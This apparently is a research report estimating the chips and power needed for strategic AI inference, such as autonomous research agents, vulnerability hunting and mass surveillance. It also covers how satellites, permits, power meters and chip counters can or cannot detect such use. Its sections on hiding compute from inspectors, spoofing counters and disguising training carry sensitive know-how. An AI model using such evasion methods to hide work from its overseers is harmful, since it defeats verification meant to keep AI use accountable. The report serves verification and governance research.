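An operator needs much more hardware to replace a whole workforce. Suppose a state assigns each of a million researchers and engineers one agent that runs day and night. If each agent runs at 50 tokens a second with 25,000 tokens of input per request, the throughput method gives a total of about 28,000 Blackwell chips, or 67,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate based on Kimi's prices is nearer 1.1 million, more than the whole yardstick fleet.

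One agent per person may also be too few. An agent that runs for 24 hours does three eight-hour workdays, and OpenAI's research organisation already uses 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or about one such agent per person. The organisation still needs its researchers, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully required at least one human intervention.

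Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily used it as heavily as Meta's staff do, or as heavily as Apple's rules allow, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 input tokens per request, that is between 3% and 67% of what the world's Blackwell GPUs could produce at the end of 2025.

The hardware needed for population-wide surveillance depends more on the kind of data than on the number of people. If a country's 100 million people each produced 100,000 tokens a day of messages, transcribed calls and web browsing (an invented but generous figure), one pass through all of it would need about 2,500 Blackwell chips, or 5,800 H100-equivalents. It would need perhaps 16 times as many if real throughput is as poor as the prices imply, but a large data centre could still supply them.

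Continuous video would need much more hardware. If the same country had 10 million cameras and the model processed one frame from each every second, at 1,000 tokens a frame, it would process 10 billion tokens a second. That would take about 210,000 Blackwell chips, or half of the yardstick fleet, even at Epoch AI's favourable rates. A sensible operator would instead use a small model to discard frames of empty streets and send only the interesting ones to the large model. This filtering, which also works for text, could cut the total many times over.

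The table ranks the uses by their lower estimates. Where there are two figures, the lower uses Epoch AI's throughput and the higher is 16 times as large, to allow for the gap with Kimi's prices. The estimates for mathematics and vulnerabilities convert spending at list prices and are probably too high.

| Use | Assumed workload | H100-equivalents | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | $220,000 of attempts in a month | 150 | 0.2 MW |
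| Intercepted text | 100 million documents a day | 460–7,400 | 0.5–8 MW |
| AI research, without experiments | 30,000 agents | 2,000–32,000 | 2–36 MW |
| Software vulnerabilities | 100,000 attempts in a month | 4,200 | 5 MW |
| Replacing a research workforce | 1 million agents | 67,000–1.1 million | 75 MW–1.2 GW |
| Continuous video surveillance | 10 million cameras | 500,000–8 million | 0.6–9 GW |

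The most worrying uses thus need less hardware than the largest ones. A campaign to find software flaws could matter a great deal to a rival while using less than 1% of a fleet of a million H100-equivalents, whereas any country would find it hard to have enough hardware for continuous video analysis with a trillion-parameter model.

### The assumptions that matter most

Speed per user can change the number of chips needed more than anything else. Epoch AI's throughput figures are for a service that gives each user at least 35 tokens a second, which allows large batches. A rack with a single user generates about 1,150 tokens a second under ideal conditions, or 16 per chip, compared with 5,900 per chip with full batches. A hundred agents with a rack each would occupy 7,200 chips. That would be a waste for research agents that work overnight, but it might be worth the money during an attack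 on a live network, when the defenders are responding. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe tests with a batch of one and "fast modes" that customers already pay extra for.

Newer chips reduce that penalty. NVIDIA reports that its latest system, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens a second. NVIDIA made the measurement itself, SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it, and the 30-fold figure is the most favourable point on a curve.

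A country with older chips would need more power for the same inference. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Nvidia cites SemiAnalysis data in which the GB300 produces up to 50 times as much per megawatt as the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports that Nvidia's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, is up to 15 times. At a ratio of 15, Anthropic's agents would need 33 megawatts instead of 2.2. H100-equivalents don't reflect this difference, because they compare the chips' peak arithmetic, and inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

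Software can matter as much as the chips. On SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, the performance of DeepSeek V4 improved 100-fold in the 26 days after its release. The starting point was presumably very poor because engineers had not yet adapted their serving software to the new model, so a second 100-fold gain is unlikely. But an analyst who used the first day's throughput would have overestimated the hardware needed by a factor of 100.

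The size of the model has a smaller effect than the length of the input. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. If, as Epoch AI guesses, half of GPT-5.5's price is margin and Kimi sells at cost, GPT-5.5 costs a little under four times as much to run. The two effects multiply when a large model works on long texts.

The remaining assumption is the deadline, which the operator chooses. A mathematical search using 1,000 times as much compute as the one on Erdős's conjectures would need 153,000 H100-equivalents, about half of Colossus 1, to finish in a month. To finish in a year, it would need 12,600, not much more than one ordinary data centre has.

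## What can be seen of inference capacity from outside?

A large AI data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. It can cover ten hectares, takes a year or more to build, and usually has rows of cooling equipment outdoors. From photographs and public records, analysts can estimate how much power the computers inside could use, often to within a factor of 1.4. Estimating computing capacity from power is harder, because the photographs don't show which chips are inside. They also don't show who uses the chips or for what.

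### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI publishes a catalogue of 96 AI data centres, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then buy satellite images of it. Cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Counting the fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

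Cooling is the most useful clue because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then lead to the number of chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

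IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The equipment overhead covers processors, memory and networking. Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for many chips, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied.

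Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder case. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch AI's work there, reports a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, based on their cooling equipment. That figure is plausible, since the substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone, which lowers the estimate to about 217 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) attributes 170 of those megawatts to the three buildings already running. Epoch AI infers from Huawei's chip sales that these three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

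Epoch AI could also tell roughly when each building started up. Coloured smears in the images showed that cooling fans were turning. Some towers had water vapour above them, and one building had cars parked outside.

The power estimates seem fairly good, although the evidence for that is limited. In principle, a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But it had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this isn't an independent test. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building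 of that size.

The factor of 1.4 doesn't include errors about the chips. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so with those chips the same 170 megawatts could support the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. An operator can also replace old chips with better ones. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that the site's computing capacity will grow 4.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028 while its power grows only 1.7-fold, so an analyst who counted fans would miss most of the growth in capacity.

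### Permits and grid connections

Public records provide a second estimate of power. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough backup for the whole site, though this is less true of the largest sites. Six estimates from different sources put the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including cooling, at 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

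The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applied similar methods to xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations. A third looked about as big as the larger of these, which suggested a total of roughly 300 megawatts. The utility's later figures matched this. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts. Permits understated the number of gas turbines. Aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35, but xAI had permission for only 15.

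Images can also expose optimistic announcements. In April 2025 the developer of a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations weren't finished.

The study found satellite images better for following construction than activity, because the outside of a data centre changes little after it opens. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an analyst who finds a site early may know a year in advance that new capacity is coming. Thermal images from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, have a resolution of 3.5 metres, which might be enough to show how heavily a site is being used. Identifying the kind of job it is running would take finer measurements, such as a record of its power use from moment to moment.

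### Sites too small to notice

Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists both concentrate on large sites. A smaller data centre may occupy an ordinary office or industrial building with none of the usual features. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing capacity.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's catalogue covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later it covered about 45% (90% confidence interval: 30% to 78%). The total delivered is uncertain because exact sales figures are often unavailable. Epoch AI has to rely on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

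Coverage of China is thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only 3 of the 86 sites then in the catalogue were Chinese and attributes this to a lack of open sources. An intelligence service has better images and other ways of finding sites, so it presumably misses fewer of them.

Typical sites seem to be small. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China by mid-2024, and gives its own figure of more than 750 EFLOP/s for projected capacity. If both figures cover roughly the same sites, the average is about 3 EFLOP/s. That equals 1,500 to 3,000 H100s, depending on the number format, and would need only 2 or 3 megawatts. Worldwide, Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (2026) reports construction at 831 sites and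 more than 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity being built. If those two figures describe the same projects, the average is about 28 megawatts.

Many strategic uses would fit in sites of that size, and at a large site they would need less power than the margin of error in the estimate. The estimate for Horinger could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, which gives a range of about 120 to 240 megawatts. The 30,000 research agents in the previous section would need at most 36 megawatts.

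### Why inference is harder to find than training

An analyst looking for a conventional frontier training run can start with the biggest campuses, but inference can be spread over many smaller sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that inference benefits from being near users because they wait less for an answer, while location matters much less for training.

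A remote site is still poor evidence of training. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab, in a region with cheap electricity. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly intends to fill at least part of it with chips for inference. Strategic inference has even less need to be near its users, because an extra tenth of a second per request makes little difference to an agent that works through the night.

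Renting makes the user hard to identify. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that SpaceX, the owner of the Colossus sites, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A change of tenant requires no new cooling towers that an outside observer could see. The terms of such deals are often secret, and Epoch AI marks its identification of the user at Google's Omaha site as speculative. At another site in Ulanqab, with 221 megawatts of IT power, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips.

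A country can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report, gives estimates from IFP, an American policy institute. In 2026 China had access to computing capacity equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them through foreign clouds. IFP expects this to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million in foreign clouds. Nearly a third of China's capacity would then be in other countries, where a satellite image might show the building but not who was renting the chips inside.

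Outside counts can also miss older chips. Epoch AI mostly limits its catalogue to data centres that opened in 2024 or later, but chips in older buildings can still run inference. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists the use of older chips as a way to avoid detection through customs records. A government could also hide a data centre from remote sensing by putting it underground or releasing its heat into a large body of water. These measures would be expensive for a gigawatt campus and presumably much easier for a site of a few megawatts.

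### Can the type of chip reveal its use?

The chips might be a better clue than the building. Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, so a chip with high bandwidth, slow arithmetic and weak links to other chips would suit inference much better than large training runs.

Nvidia's H20 partly fits that description. Nvidia designed it for China to comply with US limits on arithmetic speed, and gave it about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. Globaia lists an estimated 213,211 H20s at Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei. They equal about 32,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 255,000 in memory bandwidth. An analyst who used only the standard H100-equivalent could underestimate the site's capacity for decode by a factor of eight. But the H20's links are as fast as the H100's, so it can also be useful for training.

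Most recent chips are even less distinctive. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

| Chip | Release or target date | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | late 2023 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B300 | late 2025 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
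| Nvidia R200 | late 2026 | 19.2 | 3.0 |

Huawei's PR and DT chips have the same arithmetic speed and the same links, and differ mainly in memory. PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and DT for decode and training. Decode and training share a chip because both benefit from fast memory.

DeepSeek's plans show how easily an analyst could misread a chip purchase. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes Huawei's 950DT chip as training-focused. But according to TechNode (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 of these chips for inference and currently has no plans to use them for training. DeepSeek could later switch them to training without buying different chips.

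The same is true of other makers' chips. Google presented its TPU v7 as a chip for inference, but developers also train models on it. Amazon's Trainium chips are named for training but also run inference for customers. Groq's chips are a clearer sign of inference because they keep a model's weights in on-chip memory, which makes them very fast for each user but unsuitable for training large models. But customers already pay extra for fast answers, so an order for Groq chips would be weak evidence of strategic use.

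Commercial demand is enough to explain most of the known purchases. Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026 is based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and Tom's Hardware attributes much of the demand to DeepSeek's V4 model, which runs well on Huawei's chips. These companies would need inference chips whether or not the Chinese government had a secret programme. A large order from a buyer with no customers, such as a military institute or a new company without a product, would be stronger evidence of one, but a government could hide such an order by placing it through an established cloud company.

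### Counting a country's chips

An estimate of all the chips available to a country includes those at small sites. For China, analysts add up domestic production, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign chips rented through the cloud. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two such estimates, both of roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but expresses confidence only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude. Smuggled and rented chips are the largest unknowns. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers and, as far as its author knows, don't tell the US government either.

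Outside analysts can more easily put an upper limit on domestic production, because Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Memory shipments can therefore help analysts estimate production before the finished chips reach a data centre.

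US export policy affects how much of the rest an outsider can count. Since January 2026, Washington has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, on condition that buyers adopt compliance procedures and submit the chips for independent testing in the United States. Licensed sales should leave a record of buyers and quantities, which smuggling doesn't. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would be a very large concession for a better count, and the records still wouldn't show what the chips were used for after delivery.

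Refusing to sell chips to Chinese companies has the opposite problem, because they can rent them abroad instead. ServerNews reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, wants stricter checks on the identity and ownership of cloud customers. Such checks could identify customers that satellites can't, although they wouldn't necessarily reveal what those customers were computing.

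### What an upper limit can rule out

The visible cooling equipment at a single site sets an upper limit on its computing capacity, because chips can't keep running if the building can't remove their heat. The limit doesn't hold if some of the cooling is hidden. If every rack at Horinger were full and the power estimate were too low by a factor of 1.4, the three working buildings could hold the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, or about 370,000 with Nvidia's newest chips instead of Huawei's.

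Even the higher figure rules out continuous analysis of video from 10 million cameras, which would take at least 500,000 H100-equivalents by the previous section's estimate. The research agents and all the smaller uses remain possible.

The known sites give only a minimum for a whole country's capacity, because there may be others nobody has found. The upper limit must come from the chip count, which for China is uncertain by as much as a factor of ten. Neither limit shows how much of the capacity is in use. Epoch AI puts average power consumption at 60–80% of capacity, and a state could take over a few per cent of a large site for its own projects without adding any cooling fans.

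## Can measurements tell training from inference, and one kind of inference from another?

Electrical measurements, unlike cooling equipment, can give some idea of what the chips in a data centre are computing. Three 2026 studies tried to recognise training from chips' power draw or from readings taken on the chips themselves, and all three largely succeeded. But they treat inference as harmless, and an analyst looking for strategic use needs to know what the inference is for.

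### Why training has a pulse

The chips in a conventional training run work in step. They compute at nearly full power, then exchange their corrections to the weights, which takes less power. This cycle repeats about once a second (1 hertz). *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the computing phase as 55–80% of each cycle, with power dropping by about 30% during the exchange. The cycle appears as a narrow line near 1 hertz on a power spectrum, a graph of how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency.

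Chips that answer requests do not share a regular rhythm. The serving software usually adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Wilkins and colleagues measured the power use of A100 and H100 chips serving seven language models, and found that it closely followed the number of requests in progress. Power jumped when a request arrived and the chips processed the prompt, levelled off while they generated the answer, and fell when the answer was complete.

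The contrast grows with the size of the site. Suppose 10,000 chips each draw 850 watts at peak, and each chip's power drops by 30%. If they are all training one model, the drops coincide and add up to about 2.6 megawatts. If each chip's power fluctuated by the same amount but independently, most of the changes would cancel out. The total would typically vary by only about 26 kilowatts, because the sum of N independent fluctuations grows with the square root of N. Chips used for serving work in groups, but even if all 72 chips in a rack rose and fell together, independently of other racks, the total would vary by only about 0.2 megawatts.

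Training also takes more computation per token. Inference needs only a forward pass through the model, while training adds a backward pass to calculate corrections to the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chips then update the weights, and their power draw dips briefly because this step depends mostly on memory speed.

### How well can detectors recognise training?

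Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a vote among 400 decision trees, correctly distinguished training from everything else 98.2% of the time, using 30 seconds of readings. When they built it with data from eight kinds of chip and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time on undisguised work.

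The classifier's false-positive rate was 3.1%. At that rate, one round of readings at a site with 10,000 chips and no training would wrongly flag about 300 chips as training. One reading a second is also too slow to show a one-second cycle clearly, but the classifier can work without that cycle because it combines several signals, such as total energy and the relation between power and memory use.

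Operators control the software that normally reports these counters, so they could send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari's result therefore holds only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings and the channel that carries them, and they leave that hardware for others to build.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured current directly, without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

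The clearest mark of training was the dip during the weight update. Most of the AI signal was below 20,000 hertz, and accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 readings a second. But all of the recordings came from one chip, and the models had only 4 to 21 billion parameters, so a frontier model spread over thousands of chips might produce a different signal.

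A probe on every chip would be impractical for a foreign observer. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be enough. They simulated sites where one large job, either training or inference, took 90% of the power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest.

A real training run doesn't keep perfect time. Every round waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or when the network is congested, so the line in the spectrum drifts. To follow it, Kimpson and colleagues cut each five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame they measured how far every frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz stood above the typical level. They then searched for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

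score = (total height of the path above the typical level − penalties for changing frequency) ÷ number of frames

The heights are logarithms, and each change of 0.0625 hertz between frames subtracts one unit from the score. A drifting line gets a high score because it stays strong and changes frequency slowly. Noise also has peaks, but they lie at unrelated frequencies, so jumping between them subtracts too much for a high score.

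Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm to give false alarms at 1% of the simulated sites where the large job was inference. At that setting, it detected every large training run when the frequency typically drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% when it drifted by 1.5 hertz. A simpler test for a line at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 hertz.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when the meter averaged over a full second, because the high and low parts of the cycle then largely cancel out.

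A false-alarm rate of 1% is also too high for continuous monitoring. With 288 five-minute windows in a day, each site would produce about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into a single test for the day. In 2,000 simulated days with no large training run, this test produced only 3 false alarms.

All of these records are simulated. The training part follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against measured power. They deliberately made inference noisy, which should make the test harder, but real serving may contain regular patterns that the simulation lacks. The 96% is therefore a prediction of how well a meter could do.

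All three studies also tested disguised training, which was often harder to detect but usually ran much slower or needed much more compute.

### Why a perfect detector would still miss strategic use

Proposed agreements to restrict large training runs motivated all three studies. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, want to help enforce a proposal that would limit training but allow inference. Kimpson and colleagues define a compliant operator as one that runs only the inference it has declared.

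A detector with 100% accuracy would give the label "inference" both to a state using a finished model to search for software flaws and to a company running a chatbot. Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs included Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. Transcribing a podcast and transcribing an intercepted phone call are the same computation, so the classifier has no basis for distinguishing them. The label "inference" is equally likely under serving load and strategic use, so it doesn't help an analyst decide between them.

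A training detector could still help indirectly. If the pulse disappeared from a large site that continued to draw most of its usual power, the operator had probably moved the capacity to inference. That would be worth knowing, although a developer that had just released a new model might do the same to serve its customers. A secret research programme might also reveal itself through its experiments, because many of them train models, even if its agents looked like any other inference. (The boundary is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many answers as part of its training.)

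### What might separate one kind of inference from another?

The purpose of inference can affect the pattern of work. Chatbot use falls at night, but research agents can keep working. An agency summarising intercepted documents processes much more text than it generates. The three studies didn't try to tell such patterns apart, but measurements of ordinary serving give some idea of what a power meter would show.

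Since power follows the number of active requests, several weeks of readings should reveal a site's daily rhythm. Suppose customers' requests use 100 megawatts at the busiest hour and 60 at the quietest, and the operator adds 5 megawatts of research agents that run all day. Power use at the quietest hour then rises from 60% to 62% of power use at the busiest. An analyst might notice such a small change if nothing else changed, but new customers in another time zone could have the same effect. A large site with no daily rhythm would be more unusual, but it might be training a model or working through large batches of documents for companies that don't need an immediate answer.

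The balance between reading and writing also affects power, since Wilkins and colleagues' figures are higher for prefill (80–90% of rated power) than for decode (40–60%). If a chip is always busy and does one or the other at any moment, then:

share of time on prefill = (average power − decode power) ÷ (prefill power − decode power)

Suppose a chip averages 60% of its rated power. If prefill draws 80% and decode draws 40%, the chip spends half its time on prefill. If decode draws 60% instead, it spends no time on prefill. The same reading could therefore come from reading a lot of documents or from writing long chains of reasoning. In practice, chips often run prefill and decode at once and are sometimes idle, which makes the balance even harder to estimate.

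An analyst who knew the chips, the model and the serving software could narrow the range. For most models that use all their weights for every token, Wilkins and colleagues predicted the energy used with a median error below 5%. But they started with measurements of the same setup and a list of when requests arrived and how long they were. An analyst with a power meter would have to infer the requests from the power reading, and many different lists of requests could produce the same reading.

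Batch size is also hard to infer from power use. Power rises with the number of requests a chip handles at once until the chip reaches its limit, after which a larger batch may not change the reading. Long contexts could slow the chips and change their mix of work, but this wouldn't distinguish strategic use from commercial use, since commercial coding agents also read long histories.

More detailed readings can distinguish some inference workloads from others. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that oversees models by reading counters on the chip. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it uses 24 counters for each small program the chip runs and distinguishes families of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy. They also report that it adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. The tool that collects the readings is meant for debugging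 and is too slow to leave on for all of a company's traffic.

An inspector might still use it for short spot checks. But even without the delay, knowing the type of workload wouldn't reveal the user, because an intelligence agency could run the same open model as thousands of companies.

Some physical measurements can reveal users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that reconstructed it by observing how a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens to different parts of the network. Text would be much better evidence of purpose than power levels. But an observer would presumably have to be close to the hardware, since a meter for the whole site measures the combined power of thousands of requests.

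Batch processing could be easier to detect than other inference, but it could be mistaken for training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a group of servers that only reads prompts, or one that works through a large offline job, may repeat its steps in unison and so develop a cycle like that of training. They simulated inference with a regular pulse of requests and ran three classifiers on it, each set to mislabel only 1% of ordinary inference as training. All three labelled all 200 records as training.

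An agency reading intercepted text in bulk, or a company summarising its archives overnight, could therefore set off a training alarm. Kimpson and colleagues built the pulse into their simulation and did not measure real batch jobs, so it is unclear how often this would happen. Such an alarm would at least show an analyst that the site's workload was more regular than ordinary chat traffic.

### How much extra inference could a power meter miss?

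An analyst could also ignore the pattern of power use, estimate how much power a site needs to serve its customers, and check whether it uses more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies an easier version of this problem, in which an inspector has a perfect power meter and knows how much work the operator has declared.

Even then, the inspector can't convert energy directly into computation, because the energy per operation varies. It depends on the format of the numbers, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them and its voltage. Leaving out a smaller allowance for idle power and cooling, the most hidden work that the energy reading permits is:

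hidden work = declared work × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work uses half of a site's capacity, and the inspector knows only that each operation takes between 1.0 and 1.2 units of energy. If each hidden operation takes 1.0 unit, the inspector can't use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 10% of capacity. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, that is 10,000 H100-equivalents, five times the lower estimate of 2,000 for Anthropic's 30,000 research agents.

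The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With both limits applied, measurements on A100 chips gave a worst-case upper bound on hidden work of 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Real hardware may not be able to reach this bound, but Kimpson and colleagues found a way of running the chips that hid at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% in the case most favourable to the inspector, who could rerun the declared work under known conditions.

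A foreign analyst would usually be in a weaker position than this inspector, because the operator hasn't declared its workload to the analyst. The analyst must estimate the customers' share of that workload from outside, and the error in that estimate adds to the uncertainty about energy. A few per cent of a large site is enough for many strategic uses, so an apparent match between power and commercial demand would not rule them out.

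### What access would a foreign service need?

The detection studies assume an inspector who has the right to install equipment or receive trustworthy readings. An intelligence service would have to get the same data without the operator's permission.

| Method | Access needed | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Trustworthy counters from each chip, once a second | Training from all other work |
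| Gargiulo and Kulp | A current probe on the chip's power cables | Training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A meter on the site's supply, at least twice a second | A large training run from inference, in simulation |
| Xu and colleagues | Detailed counters for each program on the chip | Families of inference workload |

An intelligence service could read on-chip counters by breaking into the operator's computers. An operator unaware of the intrusion would have no reason to falsify the readings, as it might for an inspector. But if the service can read counters on thousands of chips, it may also be able to read the names of jobs and accounts, and learn much more from them about the purpose of the work.

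A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's would need someone inside the building, and probably repeated visits. It would also cover only a few chips. If the operator used 2% of its chips for strategic work, a probe on one randomly chosen chip would have a 98% chance of measuring other work.

The meter for a whole site is the most plausible target, since it could be at a substation or an electricity company. An ordinary billing record would be too coarse to detect training, though it could still show the daily rhythm. If it averaged power over 15 minutes, for example, each reading would cover 1,800 times the half-second that Kimpson and colleagues allow. Grid operators already treat the power swings from training as an engineering problem, so some of them may have faster records. A service that obtained these might detect a training run but would learn little about what any inference was for.

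Inspectors could learn more if the operator cooperated. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre, which would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the data. An auditor could later demand the original data behind a fingerprint and have a separate, privacy-preserving facility check whether the data complied with the rules. This check could show what the work was for, if the rules defined which uses to look for.

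Recomputing the answers is another way to check an operator's account of its inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) does this using the small rounding errors that chips make when they add numbers. These errors depend on the hardware, the software and the other work in the batch, but they are repeatable. With the right information, an auditor can reproduce an answer down to the last bit, and may not need the same type of Nvidia chip. A mismatch could reveal that the operator had changed the software or added unreported requests. However, the auditor needs the operator's records of what it ran, which a foreign service lacks.

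## How much of training is now itself inference?

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that improves a model's reasoning and its work as an agent, includes inference. The model runs inference to generate attempts at a task, and the developer then uses those attempts to adjust the weights. The detectors in the previous section, however, treat training and inference as separate jobs.

### How the loop works

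Reinforcement learning starts with a model that has finished pre-training. Chips running the current weights generate several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. A program or another model scores the rollouts. The trainer, often a separate group of chips, then changes the weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely. It sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the process repeats.

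*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) applied this to QwQ-32B, an existing open model with 32 billion weights. In each round the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 rollouts, and the trainer then adjusted the weights eight times. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and becomes more likely, and each wrong one is 0.25 below and becomes less likely.

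If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, this happens 85% of the time. Developers therefore often generate more rollouts than they train on. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model this way, and the number of rollouts in one round reached 5.7 times the planned batch. For this reason, Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference's share of compute to rise further as developers move to harder tasks.

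### How large is the share?

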